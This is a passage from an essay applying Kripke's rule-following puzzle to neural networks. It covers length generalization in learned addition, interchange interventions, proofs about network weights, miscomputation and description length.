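Simon Blackburn replied that a thing can be disposed to do something it will never get the chance to do. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. In the same way, the sum is the answer you would reach by repeating your usual procedure often enough. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break there without changing, while a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add some numbers. You could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but this doesn't show that you have the potential to become world champion.

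David Lewis thought that adding is a more natural way of going on than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian saw no notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that people know what they mean without comparing hypotheses about themselves. That objection doesn't apply to networks, because we have to infer their procedures from outside. But the function with the shortest textbook definition need not be the easiest to learn in training.

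In his own solution, Kripke stops looking for a fact about the individual that determines what they mean. Instead, we say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours often enough and their mistakes are not bizarre. This is good enough for everyday purposes, such as deciding whether to trust a grocer's sums, but a community has also done only finitely many sums. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, add that other people go on correcting a speaker, while a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, a fixed list of past judgements. We can also use agreement to judge which answers are right, but not to learn what produces them.

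### What the inside of a network can rule out

Knowing how a network works can rule out quus even when its answers are consistent with it. Suppose a network works from right to left, treats every column the same way, writes each digit before reading the next column, and remembers only whether to carry. It can't compute quus because it would write the same last digit for 10 + 10 and 60 + 60, which both have zeros in the rightmost column. Quus requires a last digit of 0 for the first sum and 5 for the second.

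By a standard result about finite-state machines, two machines of this kind with two internal states each must agree on inputs of every length if they agree on all three-column inputs. Testing the million possible three-column sums would therefore be enough to show that the network adds numbers of any length. This works only because we already know that the network has just two internal states, which rules out more complicated alternatives.

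Researchers usually learn how a network works from interventions on a sample of inputs. A component that compares numbers with 57 could stay inactive throughout an experiment on smaller numbers, and nobody would notice it.

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a related problem. A model has two inputs that are equal in every case under consideration, but only one of them determines the output. A causal abstraction that attributes the output to the other input passes all the tests on those cases, but predicts the wrong output when the inputs differ.

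In the three-digit task, suppose every test input begins and ends with the same digit, so that *z* = *x*. Under an algorithm that adds *x* and *y* first, an exchange should produce *x*′ + *y*′ + *x*. Under one that adds *y* and *z* first, it should produce *x* + *y*′ + *x*′, which is the same number. We therefore couldn't use these exchanges to determine which sum the network computes first, however many succeed.

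One reader replied that the abstraction should come with a condition, "the two inputs are equal". The post's author agreed that this would make the abstraction's predictions correct, but not its account of the mechanism. Stating the condition is good practice, but someone has to notice the correlation first. Another reader pointed out that, for any abstraction and any finite set of inputs, one can invent an underlying model that matches the abstraction on that set but differs on one further input. This is the quus problem applied to mechanisms instead of sums, and the author accepted that only extra assumptions can rule out such models.

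This kind of correlation can go unnoticed when all the numbers in a test have the same length. In three-digit numbers, for example, the second digit from the left is also the second from the right. A network that lines up the digits from the left will answer correctly until the two numbers differ in length.

### Numbers longer than any in training

The rule for addition stays the same however many digits the numbers have, so longer sums are a natural test. Barman and colleagues further trained six existing language models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers of up to 6, 15, 20 or 30 digits. They then tested each model on sums within that range and up to four digits beyond it, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

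They also tried several aids. A column encoder gives the network each number's digits by column and uses a separate component to write the answer, starting with the units. Another aid adds number features to the ordinary text, along with training that encourages the network to represent things like carries. Position labels mark each digit's column.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Aid | Accuracy in trained range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
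|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | None | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 | Column encoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| OPT-125M | 6 | None | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 | Column encoder | 100% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | None | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | Column encoder | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | None | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | Number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
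| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | None | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | Number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | Position labels | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie 7B | 30 | None | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie 7B | 30 | Number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Lucie's result is the most informative. If the model had a small chance of error at each digit, its accuracy would hardly change between 30 digits and 32. Instead, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 13.6%, so something in its method depended on the trained length. The zeros for GPT-2 and OPT without aids are less informative, because these models hadn't learned to add even within the trained range.

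Better information inside the network didn't prevent the collapse. After Llama was trained with number features, a linear probe could read the last digit of the sum from its internal state 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7%, but Llama still got almost none of the longest sums right. On a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive, the researchers put the rule in one model's prompt and trained others on written traces of each step. Both measures extended the range over which the models were accurate, but accuracy still collapsed beyond it.

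In another experiment, they gave models a complete procedure for column addition and asked them to record every step. Qwen3 32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to zero. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record, so it evidently found many of its answers some other way. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded a 0 for every digit of the answer and then gave the right total, 96,460. Over all lengths, it correctly removed the digits it had used in more than 99.9% of steps, but its carries were right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same value.

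Barman and colleagues think the quus problem predicts the collapse. We don't think Kripke's argument gives any reason to expect it, because the sceptic would raise the same doubt about a network that had just added two numbers of a million digits. The collapse is ordinary evidence that these networks didn't learn a general procedure. It is also partly evidence about how they represent long numbers, and the researchers acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this from the ability to add. The position labels contain no information about how to carry, yet they raised Qwen's accuracy on the longest sums from zero to 34.2%.

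### Trained on three digits, tested on five thousand

Other transformers have gone much further. A survey table in *Position as Probability* (2025) lists one that was trained with position labels on numbers of up to 20 digits and got 97.9% of 100-digit sums right, and another that went from 40 digits to 100 with 99% accuracy. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that models trained only on addition with the digits reversed failed beyond the trained length, but often succeeded if they were also trained on related tasks with longer inputs. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers without position hints still do poorly on longer binary sums.

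The strongest result comes from a different design, in which Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (*Differentiable Exact Learning*, 2026) trained small networks to work on an unlimited grid. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring cell. The training records show what an expert program read and wrote and how it moved, but not its internal states. After training on 250 records of decimal sums with at most three digits, the best networks made no mistakes in tests with 5,000 digits. Adding two numbers made of 5,000 nines takes 50,070,010 steps, and every one was correct. For multiplication, networks generalized from five digits to 1,000. Not every training schedule succeeded.

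This network was trained on examples of how to add, while most of the transformers were trained only on questions and answers, so the comparison is uneven. Still, the result shows that gradually adjusting weights can produce a procedure that works far outside the training range.

Papazov and colleagues also built their own version of quus, a controller for binary addition that matches the expert on every possible sum within the training lengths but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 internal states, compared with the expert's 11. Larger networks could have implemented this false rule, and no training example contradicted it, yet five of the six larger configurations still passed the tests at 5,000 digits. Something in the training favours rules that keep working on longer sums, but nobody has yet explained what.

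The choice of test inputs matters as well as their length. In an earlier version of the work, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), Papazov and colleagues compare their networks with the Neural GPU, an older design that made no errors on random sums of 2,000 binary digits but failed on structured cases such as long carries. In random binary numbers, a carry has less than one chance in 10¹⁵ of passing through a given stretch of 50 columns, so random tests would almost never include a carry that long. The researchers therefore also tested every pair of numbers made by repeating a single digit.

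They prove that no general method can take two such grid programs and compute a length at which testing can stop. The two-state adder did not have this problem because it had a fixed memory and moved in one direction, whereas a program on the grid can use unlimited space.

### What a calculator has learned

No physical device adds all integers. A pocket calculator with eight digits shows an error for 99,999,999 + 1, but we still say that it adds. One reason is that it handles every column with the same kind of circuit, so a calculator with more columns could add larger numbers. Another is that its designers intended it to add. Kripke, discussing adding machines, thought the second reason mattered more, because a machine can wear out or short-circuit, and only the designer's intentions make one output a result and another a malfunction. Nobody designs a network's procedure, so for networks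 we have to rely more on the first reason.

When we say that a network has learned addition, we are therefore idealising. We mean that its answers would still be sums if some limit were lifted and everything else stayed the same. This claim is clear only if we specify the limit, which for the networks on the grid is the size of the grid. In the 2025 version, tests of binary addition stopped at 3,850 digits because the computer ran out of memory. This is the same kind of overflow as in a calculator, and more memory would let the same network continue.

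With some transformers, lifting the limit means adding new weights, for example for positions the network doesn't yet have. What the enlarged network would do depends on the weights someone chooses, so its behavior isn't evidence about the original. Boghossian makes this point about a brain the size of the universe. But the models Barman and colleagues tested had room for much longer inputs than the ones they failed on. Lucie didn't run out of space at 31 digits, so its failure isn't like a calculator's overflow.

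Limited precision needs to be treated separately from limited memory, because adding memory doesn't change a grid controller's rule, but a rule can depend on perfect precision to work. Papazov and colleagues describe a controller that would always be correct if it could calculate with exact real numbers. However, the margin by which it favours the right action over the wrong ones shrinks at every step, so on a real computer rounding could eventually erase that margin. If we ignore rounding, we credit this controller with an ability that no physical copy would have.

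### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If a mechanism explains why a network gets familiar inputs right, the network should be more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs where that mechanism is absent. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct with five tasks: finding the name that appears only once, deciding whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction. They changed each task in two ways that shouldn't affect how one solves it, such as adding typos, switching languages or replacing dollars with another currency. Llama's accuracy fell in all ten cases, by 1 to 27 percentage points.

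The paper's best method runs interchange interventions with the new input as the source and inputs that Llama answered correctly as bases. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, Llama's answer to the new input is probably right.

The score is the chance that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the names and sentences were in another language, the method scored 0.997 on the name task, and the model's own confidence scored 0.767. With a different currency, the method scored 0.856 and confidence scored 0.631. The method was the best in eight of the ten cases and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Confidence did better when the instruction-following prompts were longer, scoring 0.931 to the method's 0.860.

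This is evidence that knowledge of a mechanism carries over to new conditions. However, researchers first need an algorithm, an alignment and a set of inputs that the model gets right, and each prediction then takes many extra runs. The method also has to run the model on the new input, so it checks an answer rather than forecasting one. Some states in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because Llama computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

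### Proofs that cover every input

Experiments test only a sample of inputs, but all of a network's weights can be examined. Gross and colleagues used the weights to prove minimum accuracies for networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Each network has a single attention head, which gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it and then copies what it attends to. The proofs cover every possible input, so their conclusions can't rest on accidental correlations in a sample.

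The proof that guaranteed 95.3% accuracy needs far fewer cases because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses them to bound performance on the rest. A proof that relies on more of the mechanism takes about a sixteenth as many operations but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy.

The guarantee weakens because the weights also contain small irregularities that nobody can explain. A proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way, and their worst-case effect grows with every component they pass through. The networks had only one layer, and this growth is a serious obstacle to proofs about larger ones. Checking every case is impractical because there are about 10⁶⁰ pairs of 30-digit numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list later uses of the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

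Papazov and colleagues proved results for infinitely many inputs by simplifying a trained network. They ran the network, grouped its internal states into clusters, and treated each cluster as one state of a small program. They then proved that this program takes the same steps as the expert on numbers of any length. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote the eight proofs, which cover addition, multiplication and a program that can simulate any Turing machine.

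The proofs are about the extracted programs. They apply to a network itself only if its internal states keep following the extracted pattern on every further input. In one example the pattern stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which makes this likely but doesn't rule out an exception on an untested input.

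## Is a near match the algorithm with errors, or another algorithm?

Suppose that on one input, a network departs from the algorithm it otherwise follows. In the task with two pairs of shapes, for example, the network seems to check whether each pair matches and then compare the results, as the usual algorithm does. But when the second pair is a triangle and a diamond, the network's state for whether that pair matches is the one that identical shapes normally produce, and its final answer is wrong.

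Geiger and colleagues discuss a case like this in their 2025 paper on implementation. By their definition, the network strictly implements a patched algorithm rather than the usual one. In the patched algorithm, the second check gives "match" for two identical shapes and also for a triangle with a diamond. This algorithm gets every answer and exchange right, yet most of us would rather say the network follows the usual algorithm but mistakes a triangle and a diamond for the same shape.

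We can call a near match the usual algorithm with errors only if we prefer the usual algorithm. Geiger and colleagues say that an internal state represents something if it carries the information, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. A probe can test the first condition and an interchange intervention the second, but the third depends on which algorithm we choose. The state is wrong about the triangle and the diamond if it stands for "the second pair matches", but it is never wrong if it stands for "the second pair matches or is a triangle with a diamond". A sufficiently detailed algorithm can treat any mistake as correct in this way, so a state seems able to misrepresent only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate algorithm. Many philosophers think that nothing represents unless it can misrepresent, so without that preference we might have to stop saying that the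 network represents sameness at all.

An experimenter could still make the state wrong under the patched algorithm, for example by setting it to "match" for a circle and a square. But this wouldn't explain a mistake the network makes without interference.

We can use exchanges to find where the mistake arises. If it arises in the second check, copying that check's state from the triangle-and-diamond run into another run should reproduce the error there, and replacing the state in the triangle-and-diamond run with one from a pair that really differs should correct the answer. If the mistake arises elsewhere, neither should happen. But the patched algorithm predicts the same results, so these exchanges give us no reason to prefer either algorithm.

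### Correction, simplicity and prediction

Geiger and colleagues tentatively suggest three reasons to prefer the usual algorithm. One is that the larger system around the network may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. The usual algorithm would then be an ideal that the network moves towards.

Training corrects a network in a similar way, but the loss depends only on the answer. Training could repair the faulty check, or it could leave the check alone and add a second exception that reverses the final answer for this pair. Correction therefore gives us a standard for answers but not for steps. Correction also depends on the training data. Training on single negations, for example, made DeBERTa worse at double ones. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so whatever causes the exception remains.

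The usual algorithm is also simpler. This matters if networks tend to learn simple procedures, and Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that both people and networks learn in ways consistent with compression. That is a good reason to expect a simple algorithm before we examine a network. But once we have found an exception, we know that this network didn't learn exactly the simple one. Choosing by simplicity alone would also favor an algorithm that always answers "true", which is simpler still. We have to weigh simplicity against fit, and the argument includes no method for doing so.

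The last way to tell an algorithm with errors from a different algorithm is to test predictions about new inputs. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who solves the task for shapes and faces. If the child has learned to compare pairs in general, the same procedure should work for arrows that point up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child fails with arrows, we should conclude that the child's inner state represented sameness only within a limited domain.

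This is a good reason to prefer a general algorithm to a list of past answers, but the patched algorithm isn't a list. It makes the same predictions as the usual one about arrows, and a better prediction about the triangle and the diamond. It has the same form as quus, except that we have already tested the network on the exception. As long as the network doesn't change, the patched algorithm can predict worse only if we have misjudged how far the exception extends. For example, if the error disappears when the triangle is larger, a patch that covers every triangle with every diamond may be wrong about most of them. Further training may also remove the exception and leave the rest of the procedure intact. The predictive argument therefore favours the usual algorithm if exceptions are fragile and the patched one if they are stable, which we have to test.

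### Rules as approximations

Researchers had a similar argument in the 1980s, when connectionists began to model the mind with neural networks instead of symbols and rules. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compared symbolic models to classical mechanics and networks to quantum mechanics. Symbolic rules approximately describe the large-scale behaviour of a network, whose numerical laws are exact. A theory of the network should explain where the approximation holds and why.

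His example is a network that answers questions about one electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistor increases. Its designers built in the knowledge by hand, but no single unit contains Ohm's law. Each of many units pushes the answer toward one combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow, and the units influence one another hundreds of times before the network settles. Parts of the answer become fixed in essentially the same order as in a program that applies rules one by one. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network provably reaches the right answer, as if it contained the laws. With less time, it is more likely to make mistakes. If the question contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many constraints as it can, even if that means violating Ohm's law.

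On this view, a near match is normal. The usual algorithm is a good approximation. The patched one fits better but explains no more, because it adds a special clause for the exception, whereas in the network the same numerical process produces both the exception and the right answers. Similarly, astronomers could have added a clause about Mercury to Newton's laws, which would have given the right orbit without explaining it.

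If the algorithm is an approximation of this kind, its failures should become more common as conditions get further from the ideal. Retrieval by position in language models fits this pattern fairly well, since it works at the ends of a list and weakens towards the middle. A failure on a single odd pair of shapes fits only if we can say what makes that pair difficult.

Smolensky also thought that we can't generally trace a failure of representation to a particular state, because each state works only as part of a large causal system. If replacing one state repairs the answer about the triangle and the diamond, we have traced the failure to that state, but only because the rest of the network matches the algorithm so well.

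The comparison with physics leaves it unclear whether the rules are really there, since classical mechanics is strictly false. Louise Antony and Joseph Levine raised a related objection in a commentary published with Smolensky's article. They argued that descriptions at different levels don't conflict, so if symbolic rules and networks do conflict, it is misleading to talk of levels and approximation. In a partial match, we think the two descriptions do conflict, but only for particular inputs and exchanges, where the description of the network is right.

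### Implementing the rules, or failing to explain thought

In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn gave connectionists a much starker choice in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. A native English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone using a phrase book could learn either sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the native speaker's ability systematic, and they explain this systematicity by saying that the two sentences, and the two thoughts, consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

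*Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma for neural networks. If a network has representations with constituent parts and operates on them according to their structure, it implements the symbolic system and offers no alternative to it. If it doesn't, it leaves systematicity unexplained. Chater and Oaksford (1990) responded to the dilemma in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, arguing that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement.

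The dilemma doesn't cover a network that has shared states for half its vocabulary and separate states for the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn would deny that any mind is divided this way, but a trained network can be. Their idea still suggests a useful test, swapping the parts. Suppose the shapes network gets a triangle followed by a diamond wrong but a diamond followed by a triangle right. Order makes no difference to whether two shapes match, so the network must handle at least some pairs separately, and the error looks less like a slip in a general procedure.

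Fodor and Pylyshyn also point out that a symbolic machine needn't contain an explicit statement of its rules, since the whole program can be wired in, but it does need explicit data structures for the program to work on. In the BERT case, a network could therefore implement INFER without storing its four lines anywhere, but it would need a state for *lexrel*.

They attribute many errors to the symbolic system's physical implementation. Behaviour depends on both the rules and the medium that carries them out, so errors caused by noise or limited memory aren't evidence against the rules. This follows Chomsky's (1965) distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of it. His theory describes an ideal speaker and sets aside the effects of memory limits, distraction and errors, whether "random or characteristic".

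Hardly anyone can follow the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved," and critics took this as a sign that people don't have a general rule for putting one clause inside another. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily understand a sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, which also has clauses inside clauses. Limited memory can explain the difference, because readers of the difficult sentence have to hold three nouns in mind before they reach the first verb. People may therefore have the general rule but fail to apply it when it demands too much memory.

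Someone who says that a network "adds, but with errors" should name the cause of the errors and show that removing it makes them rarer. Otherwise, the distinction between competence and performance could protect any hypothesis. We could credit a network that always answers "true" with perfect competence and terrible performance. The position labels that helped Qwen with long sums provided this evidence for some of its errors. The errors on the triangle and the diamond have no obvious cause of this kind, since these shapes need no more memory than others and the same weights produce the error every time. Chomsky would set aside characteristic errors as well, but in a network they are often the best evidence of the procedure. For example, errors on numbers at opposite sides of the circle revealed the pizza procedure.

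### Computing wrongly, or computing something else

Philosophers of computation use the term "miscomputation" for when a machine computes incorrectly. Piccinini, in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, includes cases where the designer, programmer or user made the mistake. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, also treat malfunction as one type among several.

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, rejects the idea that a system can compute incorrectly. One of his examples is an AND gate, which should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1. It works by checking whether the sum of two voltages exceeds a threshold. If the gate becomes too sensitive, it outputs 1 when either input is 1, as an OR gate does. We would normally say that it computes AND wrongly, but Dewhurst says that the faulty component computes OR correctly, because the only rule it follows is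 the one its physical structure now embodies.

By this reasoning, the shapes network computes the patched algorithm without error. The argument is even stronger for networks than for gates, because the network's procedure, unlike a gate, never had a blueprint. Dewhurst concedes that some malfunctions might count as miscomputation if computing requires representing something, since a representation can be wrong. But this raises Geiger and colleagues' problem again, because we can't say that the state is wrong until we have decided what it represents.

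*How to Explain Miscomputation* (Tucker, 2018) makes the choice less stark by defining miscomputation as computing in a way that violates a norm. We then have to say both what the system computes and what it should compute. The system's physical structure determines what it computes, and the norm can come from outside, for example from the designer's intentions. A system with a dead battery isn't miscomputing, because it isn't computing.

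We can then keep both descriptions of the shapes network. It computes the function that the patched algorithm describes, and it should give the answers of the usual one. But the people who trained it asked only for right answers. The network violates that norm when it gets the triangle and the diamond wrong, but it violates no norm about steps, because nobody required it to check the pairs separately. Tucker's account therefore lets us call the wrong answer an error, but not an error in carrying out the usual algorithm. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) proposes a first classification of errors for systems that learn from data, based on levels of abstraction.

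### What the exceptions cost

Description length gives us a way to weigh simplicity against fit. Take a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such sums and 199 possible answers, so one answer takes log₂ 199, or about 7.64 bits, and a full table of the network's answers takes about 76,000. If the network usually adds correctly, we can state the rule for addition and list the exceptions. For *k* exceptions, the list takes

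log₂ C(10,000, *k*) + *k* × log₂ 198

bits. The first term identifies the sums that the network gets wrong, and the second gives its answer to each, which is one of the 198 wrong ones.

| Exceptions | Bits to identify the sums | Bits for the wrong answers | Total beyond the rule | Saving over the full table |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 450 | 380 | 830 | 99% |
| 500 | 2,860 | 3,810 | 6,670 | 91% |
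| 5,000 | 9,990 | 38,150 | 48,140 | 37% |
| 9,950 | 450 | 75,910 | 76,360 | 0% |

The last row describes a network that guesses, since choosing at random among 199 answers gives about 50 right ones. Calling this "addition with errors" saves nothing, and the description still has to include the rule. The saving shrinks gradually from the first row to the last, and there is no particular number of exceptions at which the description stops being reasonable.

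The figures assume that the errors have no pattern. Suppose the network leaves out the carry whenever both numbers end in 9 and the first is below 50, so that 29 + 39 gives 58. It still makes 50 errors, but one line now describes them all, and that line takes perhaps 20 bits instead of 830 if our vocabulary already includes digits and carries. Someone who notices the pattern after finding 20 of the errors can also predict the other 30, which merely listing the first 20 would not allow. The modified algorithm is therefore a better description of this network than the original algorithm with a list of errors, even though the network gets 99.5% of sums right.

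Even a large number of errors can be described briefly if they follow a pattern. A network that never carries from the ones column gets 4,500 of the 10,000 sums wrong. Listing those errors would take about 44,000 bits, but "leave out the carry from the ones column" takes very few. This network could still follow every other step of the school method, while a network with only 50 scattered errors might not follow any of the steps.

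When errors are scattered, description length can't settle whether the network implements addition with errors or another algorithm. The total is the same whether we count the 830 bits as part of a modified algorithm or as a record of where addition fails. The argument for "addition with errors" needs another basis, such as evidence that the errors disappear under better conditions.

The calculation also treats all wrong answers as equally likely. Nearly three quarters of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were ten too high or ten too low. If every error were like that, specifying each wrong answer would take one bit instead of 7.6, and 50 exceptions would take about 500 bits in total.

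A more serious limitation is that the calculation scores only outputs. A memorised table with 50 misprints and a circuit that adds but errs on the same 50 sums can give identical answers, so both get 830 bits. To distinguish them, we would have to include the results of exchanges in the data. A single intermediate variable has 100 million ordered pairs of base and source. If all the circuit's errors occur in computing that variable, exchanges fail only when the source is one of the 50 inputs, which is about half a million exchanges. Identifying those inputs takes 450 bits and accounts for every failure. The table has no place that holds the variable, so exchanges would fail throughout, and the steps of addition would do little to shorten the record.
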